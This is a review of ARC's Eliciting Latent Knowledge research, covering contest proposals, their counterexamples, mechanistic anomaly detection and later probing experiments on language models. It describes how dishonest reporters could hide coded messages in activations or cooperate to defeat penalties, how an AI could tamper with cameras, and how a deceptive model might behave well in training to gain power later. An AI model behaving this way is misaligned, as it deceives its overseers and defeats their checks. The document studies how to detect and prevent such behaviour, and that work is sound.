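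The search for the smallest change then finds the code by itself. Twenty binary activations can distinguish about a million requests, whereas actually changing the diamond's location might affect 500 activations and their relations to one another. The procedure therefore changes those twenty activations and leaves the diamond's location as it was. The answers that follow pass every test of plausibility, because the reporter works out what a person would expect and answers accordingly.

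In the test with the secret theft, the signal shows that the person expects the diamond to be gone, so the reporter answers that it is gone. In a real theft, nobody has altered the signal, so the reporter answers that the diamond is safe.

### Removing the messages

*ELK Thought Dump* suggests a possible weakness in this reporter, which always looks in the same place for its instructions, while an honest reporter looks in different places for different questions. Demski asked whether a developer could repair the proposal by penalising this behaviour but did not work out how. A later writer replied that a reporter could spread its messages throughout the predictor instead of keeping them in one place.

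The same writer considered adding random noise to the predictor after each change, hoping to scramble any message. A developer would compare how often the noise altered a reporter's answers in changed and ordinary scenes, and penalise a large difference. But a message can survive noise if the reporter stores several copies. Suppose the noise flips each activation with a probability of 10%, and the reporter stores every digit of its message 11 times and reads the majority. Each digit is then wrong only about 0.03% of the time. The honest reporter might even receive a larger penalty, since noise can damage the facts it reads, while a robust message could include a description of the original scene.

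Copying the digits alters more activations, so the developer could add noise and also penalise large changes. A message of 20 digits with 11 copies of each alters up to 220 activations. The combined penalty then favours honesty if an honest change alters only 50 activations, but still favours the message if an honest change alters 500. The result depends on how widely the predictor spreads its information about the diamond, which is another form of the problem with reporters that have no fixed place to look.

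Other terms in the loss can also outweigh a penalty on the size of changes. In one counterexample, a reporter makes larger changes than necessary so that the video shows what the person asked for. A human simulator can then answer correctly without any code, and its better answers may reduce the loss by more than the penalty adds.

Another suggestion was to train several reporters and have one make the change while another answers the questions. The second reporter would not have learned the first one's code. If the answers were wrong, the developer would know that at least one of the pair was dishonest, and could penalise both and test them again with other reporters. The writer objects that separately trained reporters might arrive at the same code, or that training might produce reporters able to break one another's codes.

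The writer thought the most promising approach was to combine Demski's test with the compressed summaries proposed by Adam Jermyn and Nicholas Schiefer and by P. One reporter would change the full state, a compressor would summarise the result, and a second reporter would answer from the summary alone. The compressor should discard any message left in the state, because it contains no information about the scene. However, the developer could not tell which reporter had caused a bad answer and would have to penalise both, which favours a pair that cooperates. The first reporter could then hide its message in details that affect the prediction and that the summary has to keep. For instance, if a question concerns the lighting in the room, the first reporter could encode its instructions in the exact angle of a shadow.

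## Training reporters for a sequence of stronger predictors

The proposals so far train a reporter for a finished predictor, whose concepts may already be far from human ones. Derek Shiller, Beth Barnes and Nate Thomas, and Oam Patel won prizes for proposals that start with a weak predictor and work upwards. As the Alignment Research Center describes them, a developer trains a series of gradually more complex predictors, M1 to MN, and a reporter for each, R1 to RN. The regulariser penalises the difference between one reporter and the next, and ignores how complex the reporters are in total:

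loss for R(k+1) = answer loss + λ × size of the change from R(k)

Developers might end up with such a series anyway. Christiano and colleagues mention that developers may have to train a predictor in rounds, on increasingly sophisticated plans, before it can predict what those plans would do.

### Two assumptions

The first assumption is that direct translation is the simplest or fastest way to answer questions about M1. In the Game of Life, for example, M1 might track gliders and other objects much as people do, so each dictionary entry only has to point to the right variable. But M1 can't be too weak. If it forecasts the video from statistical patterns in the pixels and has no variable for the diamond, the reporter has nothing to translate, and an accurate one has to work from the video as a human simulator does.

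The second assumption is that updating an honest reporter for the next predictor always takes a smaller change than switching to simulation. The switch has a minimum size because the reporter has to acquire a model of human reasoning. If neighbouring predictors are similar enough, the update should be smaller than this minimum.

Suppose a human simulator has a length of 20 units, a translator for M1 has a length of 10, and each new predictor requires 5 more units of dictionary. After 18 updates, the translator for M19 has a length of 100, so a plain complexity penalty would favour the simulator by 80 units. Under the penalty on changes, the translator's penalty is 10 at the start and 5 at every later step, against 20 for the simulator each time, so the translator is favoured at every step.

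This works only if the developer fixes each reporter before training the next. If training could adjust the whole series at once to minimise the sum of the changes, the total for the honest series would be 10 + 18 × 5 = 100 units. The total for a series of simulators would be only 20 units, all from the first reporter, because a simulator works with every predictor of the same video. The penalty on working with many predictors was meant to exploit this same property. The sum of the changes is therefore equivalent to the complexity penalty.

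The switch to simulation may also require a smaller change to the reporter as the predictors improve. Christiano and colleagues point out that a real predictor needs a good model of human behaviour, which the reporter could probably reuse. They did not concentrate on this possibility, because a reporter that models people by itself is a simpler and more general counterexample. For a sequence of reporters, though, the timing of the reuse matters. If M10 contains a model of people that a reporter can use with 3 units of extra machinery, an update of 5 units is no longer the smaller change, and the developer would need smaller steps. Adding the 90 units of new dictionary takes at least five updates if each must be smaller than 20, but more than 30 if each must be smaller than 3.

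The Alignment Research Center compares these entries to an optimistic view common among machine learning researchers. On this view, developers can make a system honest early in training and expect it to stay honest, because staying honest takes only small updates and becoming dishonest would take a larger one. The entries turn that expectation into a procedure, and the counterexample to them is also an objection to the view.

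### A second way of predicting

Taking smaller steps helps only if a large change in the predictor can be divided into small ones. The Alignment Research Center argues that there may be fundamentally different ways of predicting the world, which it calls modes, with no obvious intermediates between them. One predictor of the Game of Life might track objects such as gliders and another might track single cells. A predictor can still move smoothly from one mode to the other by computing both forecasts and averaging them:

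forecast = (1 − w) × forecast from objects + w × forecast from cells

The developer can raise the weight w from zero to one in arbitrarily small steps. But an honest reporter for this predictor needs a translator for each mode, and the second translator is just as long when w is 1% as when it is 99%.

Suppose a translator for the cell mode takes 80 units and a human simulator that reads the cell mode's video takes 20. The reporter has to add all 80 units before it can translate the new mode, so even if the developer raises w in 100 steps, the addition does not divide into 100 updates of 0.8. Simulation remains the smaller addition.

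When the weight w is very low, the reporter may do neither. Suppose the accuracy it would gain by using the cell mode is worth 200w units.

| Weight of the cell mode | Value of using it | Net gain from adding a translator | Net gain from adding a simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2 | −78 | −18 |
| 10% | 20 | −60 | 0 |
| 20% | 40 | −40 | 20 |
| 50% | 100 | 20 | 80 |

The simulator becomes worth adding once the weight passes 10%. The translator would not be worth adding until the weight reached 40%. By then the simulator already answers every labelled question about the cell mode correctly, so a translator would add 80 units without improving accuracy.

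Building the translator one concept at a time does not change this if all the concepts are alike. If there are 40 concepts that take 2 units each, every entry is worth a fortieth of the total, so each becomes worthwhile at the same weight of 40%. If some concepts are unusually easy to translate, training may add those entries before the simulator. In ARC's worst case no entry is that easy, because describing even one human concept in the predictor's terms can take more space than the whole human model.

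The likely result is a mixture of translation and simulation. The Alignment Research Center suggests that such a reporter might switch between the two depending on how the predictor represents a piece of knowledge. In the illustration, suppose a thief fakes the video and both modes represent the theft. If the reporter averages its answers using the predictor's weights, it gives an 80% chance that the diamond is gone when w is 20%, and a 10% chance when w is 90%. The reporter becomes less honest as the old mode's weight falls, even though only the weights change. The result is worse if only the cell mode represents the theft, because the reporter then answers that the diamond is safe whatever the weights are.

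One commenter on the contest results suggested exploiting gradient starvation, in which a network that already achieves a low loss using one set of features has little incentive to learn others. This might keep the reporter relying on the old mode and delay the addition of a simulator, perhaps until the AI could solve the problem for its successors. The commenter called this a random thought and did not develop it. A reporter that relied only on the old mode also could not report anything that only the new mode represents.

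### A translator inside the predictor

The counterexample would be weaker if good predictors connected their modes instead of averaging them. The Alignment Research Center imagines a predictor that simulates most of the grid with gliders and the important regions with cells. When a glider enters an important region, the predictor has to convert it into a pattern of cells, so it must contain a dictionary between the two modes. The reporter could easily extend its own translator by using that dictionary. The predictor could also switch regions to the cell mode one at a time, which would give the reporter a series of intermediate predictors to adapt to.

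However, the predictor will acquire this dictionary only if it improves the forecasts more than other uses of the same capacity. The proposal matters most where translation is more complex than either mode. For example, the rules for single cells are very short, while the patterns of large objects may be very long. If the dictionary takes 80 units and the cell mode takes 30, the predictor might do better to use the 80 units to improve the cell mode until the old mode is no longer needed. The Center finds it easy to assume that this would happen but does not derive it. The assumption would fail for a predictor that lacked the capacity to simulate everything with cells and constantly had to pass objects between the modes.

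### Translating each predictor into the one before

Another commenter proposed training a reporter on human answers only for M1, and connecting the stronger predictors to M1 through a chain of mappings. The developer would train a mapping from the activations of MN to those of M(N−1), treating each activation of the weaker predictor as a question to answer, and then train further mappings down to M1.

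This removes the need for human labels in most of the chain, because a developer can run two neighbouring predictors on any scene, including one that would fool people, and record both sets of activations.

The mapping can still be dishonest if it works out what the weaker predictor would compute instead of translating what the stronger one represents. The commenter thought this was qualitatively better than the original problem, because M(N−1) is only slightly less complicated than MN and so takes a lot of space to simulate. In the illustration, the 80-unit translator for the cell mode loses to a 20-unit human simulator, but it would beat a simulator of the previous predictor if that simulator took 90 units.

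The commenter also described how the variant could fail. Extra complexity might bring almost no improvement for several predictors in a row, until one predictor suddenly used all of it. Translating that predictor's state into the previous predictor's terms might then be harder than simulating the previous predictor. The commenter suggested that P's method, which generates the predictor's state from an answer and applies Bayes' rule, might reduce this problem, but did not work out how.

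The averaging predictor causes a more direct failure because it still contains the old mode. A mapping can reproduce the previous predictor's activations by copying them from that mode, which takes almost no space and leaves out everything that only the new mode represents. Training on more scenes makes this worse. When the new mode predicts a theft that the old one misses, the training target is still the previous predictor's activations, so an honest mapping receives a higher loss than a copying one. Human labelling errors favour the human simulator in the same way.

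Errors can also accumulate along the chain. If each mapping preserved 99% of the relevant facts and the losses were independent, a chain of 100 mappings would preserve about 37%.

### Requiring reporters to agree

The proposal to train several reporters for one predictor and select those that agree lacks the plausible source of honesty that a sequence of reporters has in its first member. The Alignment Research Center objected that the proposal needs direct translators in the group to begin with.

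Suppose the units in the illustration are bits, and each extra bit halves the chance that training produces a particular reporter. A 100-bit translator is then about 10^24 times less likely than a 20-bit simulator, so no group of reporters that anyone could train would be likely to contain such a translator.

Even if some other method put 50 translators into a group with 950 simulators, selecting for agreement would favour the simulators. Translators agree with one another because they report the same facts, and simulators agree because they imitate the same people. In a scene that fools people, each translator disagrees with about 95% of the other reporters and each simulator with about 5%. If the developer penalised disagreement in the loss, training would push the translators towards simulation.

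Using different labellers would help in some scenes. A reporter that imitates engineers and one that imitates guards might disagree about a trick that only engineers would notice. If neither group would notice the theft, both reporters would answer that the diamond is safe. Agreement between reporters is more useful if the developer already trusts one of them.

### Picking the honest reporter after training

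The earlier suggestion to look for a minority of reporters that behave unusually came from Thomas, the entrant who questioned P's generator. The objection was that modified human simulators can form many such minorities. For example, if no training scene contains a shadow longer than a certain length, a simulator could give a different answer whenever one appears. Under the same assumption about bits, about a billion modifications take 30 bits to specify, and each produces a 50-bit reporter that is about 10^15 times more likely than the translator. An outlier is therefore far more likely to be an unusual simulator than a translator, and the largest cluster is likely to be dishonest too.

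Thomas first answered that the method was meant to build up evidence gradually. He then conceded that one known difference between translators and simulators would provide almost no evidence, and compared the search to halving an infinite haystack to find a needle. In the illustration, the number of modified simulators shorter than the translator is finite, at around 2^80. Eliminating half of the remaining simulators with each test would take about 80 independent tests that every translator passed.

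He had also asked the contest's organisers whether people could identify the honest reporter by inspecting several trained ones. An organiser replied that they would consider the problem basically solved if somebody could tell which of two reporters was honest, but that people might think of nothing better than the existing proposals, all of which had counterexamples.

Another reader saw little difference between selecting a reporter after training and using a regulariser, since a developer could add any sufficiently precise test to the loss. The reader expected regularisation to be much more efficient, because a training process biased towards dishonest reporters might never produce an honest one to select. Thomas agreed that the two approaches are equivalent only where a developer can convert one into the other, and thought an honest reporter might be easy to recognise but hard to train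 for.

One reason to keep a test out of training, given in a further reply, is that feedback during training may reward a reporter for deceiving the test. Suppose one dishonest reporter in 1,000 passes a test by accident. If a developer trains ten reporters and applies the test only at the end, the chance that at least one dishonest reporter passes is about 1%. If the test is part of the loss, gradient descent can search for a reporter that passes it. But if all ten reporters are dishonest, a test kept out of training will usually reject them all, leaving the developer with no reporter.

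## What later theoretical work kept and dropped

ARC's 2021 advice for a developer with little time to prepare also relied on many reporters. The developer would reject a plan if any reporter reported tampering, so nobody had to pick out the honest one. ARC reasoned that a reporter that does well in training but fails later has most likely failed by behaving like a human simulator, so if reporters disagree, the developer should believe the alarming answer that a person would not have given. This rule fails if training rewards any reporter for giving alarming answers or for differing from the others.

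Besides the penalty that supplies only noise, ARC singled out a combination of specificity, complexity and computation time. Developers could adjust the balance between speed and complexity, but specificity had to have exactly the same weight as complexity. In the earlier illustration, a higher weight on specificity rewarded a human simulator for memorising its predictor, while a lower one would give the translator less credit for what it reveals about the predictor.

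The labels should also vary, with some from people likely to make different mistakes, a few from extremely careful work, and others from scenes chosen to be hard for a simulator. Developers would withhold some data from the predictor so that it could not reliably infer what the labellers could detect. ARC thought this approach might work in practice for an ordinary ontology mismatch, but would almost certainly fail for large models that had learned to run their own optimisation.

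### Removing the shortcuts

The report also described three more ambitious ideas. One was to combine the penalties with imitative generalisation, which searches for information that helps people do a task well, instead of training a model to do it.

Suppose the developer knows the shortcut that defeated the penalty on late variables, which is to answer "safe" as soon as it is clear that people will believe the diamond is safe. The developer can build this rule in and train only the component that works alongside it. In the earlier illustration, training would then favour a translator, which saves far more steps than waiting for people's belief to be settled. The developer then deletes the rule, leaving an honest reporter.

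In general, developers won't know the shortcuts, which depend on the predictor, the people and the data. ARC proposed having people with AI assistants play the training game as well as they could, using dishonest tricks if those helped, while training searched for information that raised their score and gave it to them. They would then use that information to answer truthfully. This works only if the search finds tricks as well as gradient descent does. Writing the tricks in a form that people can use may also take more computation than building them into a network.

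### Letting a search complete the dictionary

The specificity penalty failed when the predictor had a short description and the translator had a long one. ARC's second idea was to shorten the translator. If the predictor represents quarks, the reporter does not have to store the exact arrangement that makes a diamond. It can store a few facts, for example that diamonds are rare, hard and sparkly and occur in the Earth's mantle, and then search for an arrangement that fits them. The penalty would count only the stored facts.

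In the earlier illustration with a predictor of length 30, the dishonest pair took 50 units and the honest pair at least 100. If 15 units of facts were enough to recover the whole translator, the honest pair would take 45.

A human simulator fits the same facts, because the things people believe to be diamonds are also rare, hard and sparkly. The search will return the simulator unless the stored part rules it out, and in this illustration the stored part has fewer than five units left for that. ARC hoped that training could find a way to exclude the simulator, but did not know whether any description that did so would be short enough.

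### Why a reporter is consistent

ARC was probably most excited about the third idea, which it admitted was vague. People expect a diamond that is in the room after ten minutes to still be there after eleven, and both reporters give answers that meet this expectation. The translator does so because something in the predictor makes diamonds persist, while the simulator does so because it searches for a story that people would find consistent. If developers could trace these reasons, they could tell the reporters apart.

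ARC used "reason" to mean a way of verifying that a model probably has some property. The crudest way is to run the whole model on many inputs. A better way might be to identify a neuron that represents "diamond present at ten minutes", another that represents "diamond present at eleven minutes", and a strong connection between them.

A regulariser could favour reporters whose consistency has a short explanation, or one that depends more on the predictor than on the reporter. ARC also considered treating such an explanation as evidence for the hypothesis that the predictor and the person are describing the same reality and the reporter matches up the right parts. Suppose this hypothesis starts at odds of one to a million, and the explanation is 100 million times more likely to arise if the hypothesis is true than for a random reporter. The odds become 100 to one in favour. A simulator's machinery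 for finding consistent stories would make its answers consistent whether or not the hypothesis were true, so their consistency would not change the odds.

### Is the diamond on camera for the normal reason?

By the end of 2022, ARC had shifted the question from the reporter's answers to the predictor's forecasts. The procedure in ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* is:

1. Collect scenes in which a diamond appears on camera, and in which it is always really there.
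2. Find an explanation, called π, of why the predictor forecasts a steady image of a diamond in these scenes. For example, the cameras may be recording light reflected from a stable arrangement of atoms.
3. When a new plan leads to a forecast of a diamond on camera, test whether π explains that forecast too. If it does not, raise an alarm.

Suppose a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames. The image stays the same, but π no longer applies because the arrangement of atoms has changed. ARC argues that π would not apply even if the fake matched the diamond atom for atom. Atoms normally stay in place because small disturbances cannot dislodge them, whereas the swap is an enormous disturbance engineered to leave no trace.

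More formally, let f(x) be some property of the model's output on input x, such as whether it predicts that the diamond will appear safe, and let E[f] be its average over the training scenes. For a new input x*, the task is to work out how much of the difference

f(x*) − E[f]

comes from the mechanisms that explain the variation in training. Ordinary anomaly detection looks for unusual inputs. Here an unusual input is harmless if the model handles it in the normal way.

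This version no longer needs a reporter trained on human answers, so training can't favour a human simulator. But it does need a definition of "explanation", a way to find explanations, and a test of whether an explanation applies to a particular case. ARC was dividing its research among these three problems, and thought there was a good chance that finding the explanations would be impossible.

### Explanations weaker than proofs

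In *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) looked for a formal account of arguments that are weaker than proofs and that later arguments can overturn. They did so because ARC did not expect anyone to prove from a complex predictor's parameters that diamonds stay where they are. ARC called finding such an account central to its approach to ELK at the time.

The presumption of independence means treating two quantities as unrelated until someone points out a relation. Mathematicians use it to estimate, without proof, how often two numbers n and n + 2 are both prime. Near one billion, about one number in 21 is prime, so if the two events were unrelated, both numbers would be prime in about one case in 430. But if n is odd, n + 2 is odd too, which doubles the estimate to about one in 215. Accounting for divisibility by three lowers it to about one in 286.

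Christiano and colleagues asked whether a procedure they called a heuristic estimator could accept the arguments of this kind that seem valid without accepting spurious ones. They listed conditions its estimates should satisfy and described a simple candidate that proved inadequate. Filan (2023) interviewed Mark Xu for the podcast AXRP, and they discussed the hope that solving this problem would yield a mathematical definition of a mechanistic anomaly.

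The work overlaps with interpretability research, which studies how networks compute their outputs. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* describes the aim as combining interpretability with formal verification, using explanations written in mathematics instead of ordinary language. In *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?*, ARC expects that obstacles to its plans would probably also be obstacles to interpretability.

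### Objections from a former ARC researcher

David Matolcsi (2025), in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, explained why he had become sceptical after working at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025. His greatest worry was about facts that have no explanation inside the model. For example, a language model predicts "Obama" after "Barack" because the training data contains that pair, and the network contains no further explanation. If developers may accept that as a brute fact, they might also accept "the model behaves nicely whenever we test it", which would also be true of a deceptive model.

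ARC planned to give the search for explanations a limited budget and a loss that directed the search to what mattered. Matolcsi doubted that anyone could write such a loss. A model might know that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth without knowing that gravity explains both. A search directed toward deeper explanations could use up its budget rediscovering Newton's theory and never reach the reasoning that conceals a deception.

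Matolcsi's second post, *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection*, discusses false alarms. Suppose a robber sends a swarm of tiny robots, which never appeared in training, and the vault's AI builds its own swarm and shoots them down. The diamond is safe, but not for the usual reason. Matolcsi feared that even an unfamiliar type of drill might cause a false alarm. Others at ARC expected false alarms only in stranger cases, and he noted that nobody could settle the disagreement without something close to a working algorithm.

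ARC's proposed remedy was to test how fragile a plan is, for example by deleting half of the AI's actions from it. If the AI guards the diamond honestly, the predictor may then forecast a theft, but all the cameras will show it. If the AI has tampered with two cameras, one may then show a diamond and the other an empty pedestal.

This revives the contest idea that small changes to a plan should expose covert tampering. ARC's old counterexample, a device that cuts the power to the AI's motors unless its later actions match a code, seems to apply here too. Matolcsi raised two other cases. In the first, an honest AI is protecting two cameras from a robber who wants to tamper with them, so deleting half of its actions also produces contradictory images. In the second, an AI that hires people to tamper might pass the test, because it either hires them or does not. ARC hoped to handle this by deleting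 steps from the explanation instead of the plan, but Matolcsi never understood how that would work. For example, it is unclear what the predictor should forecast if a developer deletes the step "gravity is constant" from the explanation of an honest plan.

Matolcsi also questioned whether the method would catch a model that behaves well in training only to gain power later. ARC hoped that such a model's answers would vary with its beliefs about the world in training and with its strategy during a betrayal, so the answers would have different explanations in the two cases. Matolcsi replied that the model has the same reason in both cases, to do whatever helps it gain power.

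### What ARC kept by 2026

In 2026, a researcher who had returned to ARC answered some of these objections in the comments on Matolcsi's post. ARC had earlier expected to accept some logical facts without explanation, such as a chess queen being worth nine pawns. It now aimed to explain everything that happens inside a purely computational system, and to take as given only facts about data from outside it. "Obama follows Barack" is a simple fact of that kind, but a search that prefers simple facts would not adopt "This model always behaves nicely", because that is about as complicated as the model itself.

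The reply also dropped the idea of dividing search effort among separate questions. For a network with a trillion parameters, ARC hoped to learn a single explanation of roughly the same size during training that would help answer typical questions about the network. The explanation would leave out unimportant details, which an estimator would work out when needed. The researcher conceded that this made the agenda look much more ambitious.

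ARC's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), one researcher's personal account, describes the resulting plan. Developers would watch training, record structure as it appears in the network, use this record to estimate how often the model would cause a catastrophe, and train the model to lower that estimate.

The estimates must not assume that untested cases resemble tested ones. Suppose we want the average, over the first 2^30 whole numbers, of a function that is +1 for numbers with an even count of prime factors and −1 for the rest. Among 1,000 numbers chosen at random, 520 give +1 and 480 give −1. Ordinary sampling divides the difference of 40 by 1,000 and estimates 0.04. ARC's kind of estimator presumes that the values are balanced and unrelated, so the 1,000 results give no information about the other billion numbers. It therefore divides 40 by 2^30 and gets about 0.00000004. If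 the presumption is wrong, somebody has to supply an argument that corrects it. The same caution keeps the estimator from treating a neural network's good behaviour in common situations as evidence that it will behave well in rare ones.

ARC's matching sampling principle is the conjecture that estimators of this type can do at least as well as sampling, on average over random networks of any given architecture. For simple networks with random parameters, ARC has an algorithm that beats sampling by calculating how statistical properties of the activations change from layer to layer. The plan also requires a record of a trained network's structure, because trained networks are not random.

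Anomaly detection has become an optional part of the plan and is "mostly on the back burner", according to the same account. Nobody had turned the idea of a good result "for the wrong reasons" into a precise conjecture, and ARC was concentrating on why models achieve a low loss at all. Paul Christiano gave a similar reason in *Returning to ARC* (2026), when he came back as executive director. He still believed explanations would help define a loss in terms of the *causes* of good results, but ARC had spent little time on this because finding explanations would probably be the bottleneck.

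The plan doesn't train a reporter on human answers, so it has none of the penalties on what a reporter reads, how long it runs or how many predictors it works with. It keeps some of the contest's other ideas, including the worry about obfuscation, which is the reason for watching training in the 2026 account. Nobody may be able to understand a finished network whose workings are obfuscated, but developers might record each piece of structure as gradient descent adds it. Proposals to train reporters for a sequence of predictors had also tried to follow a model as it developed.

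### Should one counterexample be enough?

A commenter on the contest results argued that ARC excluded the most promising solutions by requiring proposals to work with every possible predictor. The commenter reasoned that many different models fit the same data, so a method has to assume something about a model's structure, and no such assumption holds for all models. A participant who later reviewed the 2021 report found it more natural to rank proposals by how much they reduced the chance of a misaligned AI. The reviewer also asked what ARC would do if powerful AI were two years away and the worst case remained unsolved.

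One way to assume structure is to make the predictor use human concepts. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) replied in the contest thread that the best predictor might be one that nobody can understand, so a developer who insisted on human concepts could end up with a weaker model and lose out to a competitor who did not. ARC accepted that this might be workable if the loss of performance were small and developers coordinated, but it wanted a solution that did not depend on coordination.

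Part of ARC's defence in the report was that the messiness of real networks could postpone a failure, but the failure would still come as models grew. As a caricature, a method that fails on a tidy network with a billion parameters might work on real networks until they reached a trillion. ARC also argued that researchers can test many strategies on paper in the time it takes to run one experiment, and that aiming for a complete solution leaves fewer candidates to examine.

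These arguments support using counterexamples to choose research topics more than they support discarding every method that has one. ARC's own practical recipe reflects this, since it consists largely of penalties to which the report had already given counterexamples. The later agenda has also moved somewhat closer to the commenter's position. The matching sampling principle is about average performance on random networks, and for a trained network ARC expects to need information about its particular structure. ARC still wants the resulting estimates to stay accurate even if the model is trying to make them wrong.

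### ARC's odds

ARC's researchers have put numbers on their hopes several times, but for different outcomes.

| Date | Source of the estimate | Odds | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2021 | Christiano, in the ARC report | About 50% | A worst-case solution to ELK is possible |
| December 2021 | Christiano, in the ARC report | 25% | Major progress within a year that changes the overall picture |
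| 2022, after the contest | An ARC researcher, almost certainly Christiano | About one third | A solution to the entire problem in the worst case |
| 2025 | ARC's usual estimate, according to Matolcsi | 10–20% | ARC's ambitious plans succeed |
| August 2026 | Christiano, in *Returning to ARC* | About 10% | ARC reaches its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers obsolete |

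The 50% estimate was Christiano's alone, since his co-authors on the 2021 report held differing views. The estimate of one third was a guess, given in parentheses with a question mark in a reply to a reader. It may cover the chance of finding a solution as well as the chance that one exists, so the fall from 50% is hard to interpret. According to the same reply, nobody had yet found a core obstruction, and ARC would probably not relax the problem until a counterexample gave a fundamental reason why solving it was impossible.

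The 10% applies to the goals as Christiano defined them, not to ELK. These were to find explanations of trained models automatically and efficiently, including for models trained on real-world data, and to use the explanations to answer questions that sampling cannot. He thought it very likely that good explanations exist for whatever computers do, but gave less than even odds that finding them is not much harder than finding the behaviour itself. Matolcsi considered even ARC's usual odds much too high. In *Steelmanning heuristic arguments*, another critic, who had spent about three months at ARC, partly withdrew earlier objections. Christiano expected that if the plan was going to fail, there was a significant chance ARC would find out within six to twelve months.

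## What experiments on trained models show about these ideas

ARC's counterexamples concern questions that a predictor could answer correctly and people could not. Experimenters need the right answers to score a reporter, so they usually create this gap artificially, for example by training a model to make mistakes they can recognise or by withholding labels they already have. Few experiments train a reporter with a penalty from the contest. Most test an assumption behind one of those penalties, such as that a network represents the truth before it computes its output.

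### Truth in the middle layers

A language model computes its answer in a series of layers, so researchers can test the assumption behind the penalty on late variables, which is that the model represents the truth before it produces a false output. They usually use a probe, a small classifier that predicts from one layer's activations whether a statement is true.

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (2023), Mallen, Brumley and colleagues fine-tuned eight open models, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, to answer correctly when the prompt contains the name Alice and to make a systematic mistake when it contains Bob. They did this for each of 12 sets of questions with two possible answers. In the addition task, when the prompt contains Bob, the models accept a sum only if the first digit of the stated answer is one too high, as in 12 + 34 = 56.

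The researchers trained probes only on Alice's prompts, where the truth and the model's output agree. A probe could therefore learn to predict either one, just as ARC's training data fits both the direct translator and the human simulator. They then tested the probes on Bob's prompts, where the two can differ, to see which one each probe had learned. They measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a probe gives a randomly chosen true statement a higher score than a randomly chosen false one, so guessing scores 0.5. The best probes recovered 89% of the gap between following Bob's mistakes and following the truth. When probes were trained on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested on the hardest quarter of Bob's, the best method scored 0.79. Following Bob would have scored 0.53, and a probe with full access to the truth would have scored 0.87, so this method recovered about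 75% of the gap.

Probes on middle layers gave the most reliable results. Early layers contained little information about the answer, and probes on later layers sometimes copied the model's false output. Mallen and colleagues therefore suggest testing each layer on the kind of data used for training and choosing the earliest one whose advantage over guessing is at least 95% of the best layer's. If guessing scores 0.50 and the best layer scores 0.90, the rule selects the earliest layer that scores at least 0.88. This rule favours earlier layers, as does the penalty on late variables.

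The experiment does not test the counterexample to that penalty, in which people's belief is settled before the truth. Bob's mistakes are simple rules that brief fine-tuning added to a model that already represented the right answers. Mallen and colleagues mostly used fine-tuning that makes small changes to the weights. When they retrained the whole network instead, the best method recovered 69% of the gap rather than 76%. There was also no real difference between the model's knowledge and the labellers'. The researchers point out that nobody could measure progress on questions that human experts really struggled with.

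Later work found similar patterns in models that nobody had trained to be wrong. *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (2026) studied small models that miscount repeated words. Probes could recover the right count, and in the middle and later layers they were more precise on lists the models miscounted than on lists the models counted correctly. The wrong answer became dominant only after 85–93% of the layers. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) found that a truth probe worked well across a broad band of middle layers in Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 3 8B models that play characters.

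But no single depth works for every model. *TRACE* (2026) examined one question that 15 models all answered falsely. In every model, some support for the truthful answer appeared before the final layer favoured a false one. Where its method corrected the answer, the layer it relied on ranged from the 3rd to the 31st. In Gemma-3-27B, the truthful answer appeared only briefly in the first layers, and the method could not correct the output.

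Middle layers can also encode the false answer a model is about to give. *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025) used probes to predict whether Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B would output "True" or "False", including when the prompt told them to deceive. The probes were most accurate at around layers 14 and 21. A probe could therefore learn to predict the output from a layer far before the last one, and requiring probes to read from earlier layers would not necessarily prevent this.

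A probe can also outperform a model's answers when the model is not hiding anything. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026), a model answered "yes" to all 1,703 questions about whether an item was valid, while probes on its activations separated valid items from invalid ones. When a model chooses between two words, its answer depends only on whether one internal number is positive. If that number were about 3 for valid items and 0.2 for invalid ones, the model would always answer "yes" even though it distinguished the two. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) therefore adds a causal check. Changing the activations along a direction associated with recognising the right answer changes the model's output, while a matched change along a direction associated with the output does not.

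Researchers have also used the quirky models to test anomaly detection, which ARC later explored as a replacement for reporters. Mallen and colleagues combined the probe scores from every layer and measured how far each new example lay from Alice's easy questions. This separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard ones with an average AUROC of up to 0.95. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) reports tests of many more detectors. Some were very accurate on particular tasks, but none worked across all models and tasks. The detector based on probe scores flags examples with unusual statistics, whereas ARC proposed checking whether the usual explanation of an output still applies.

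### Answers that obey logic

Christiano and colleagues hoped that consistency checks would make dishonesty expensive. Burns and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tested a much simpler check that needs almost no labels. Their method, contrast-consistent search, looks for a probe that treats a statement and its negation as opposites. If the probe gives them probabilities p and q of being true, then

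loss = (p + q − 1)² + min(p, q)²

The first term penalises probabilities that do not add up to one, and the second penalises uncertainty. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 have a loss of 0.01, while two probabilities of 0.5 have a loss of 0.25.

This loss does not refer to truth. People who would believe a statement would usually disbelieve its negation, so a human simulator could score as well as a direct translator. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, showed that the method can find features other than truth. For example, when a prompt mentioned a character's opinion, the probe could learn whether the character agreed with a statement instead of whether the statement was true. They also compared the method with principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which activations vary most and ignores consistency. The two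 methods agreed more often than independent methods with the same accuracy would have, which suggests that the consistency condition had little effect on which feature the method found.

This is surprising for features such as an irrelevant word in the prompt, which should cancel out because it is the same for a statement and its negation. Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, explain that such a feature can still change how the model represents the difference between the statement and its negation. To correct for this, they group similar pairs and normalise each group separately.

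Contrast-consistent search had another weakness on the quirky models. It recovered 54% of the gap when it used only Alice's easy questions, but 15% when it used all the questions, including Bob's. Its main attraction was being able to use unlabelled questions, but those questions made it worse. However, Mallen and colleagues found that if these probes worked well on Alice's questions, they rarely switched to copying Bob's mistakes, while other probes were harder to predict.

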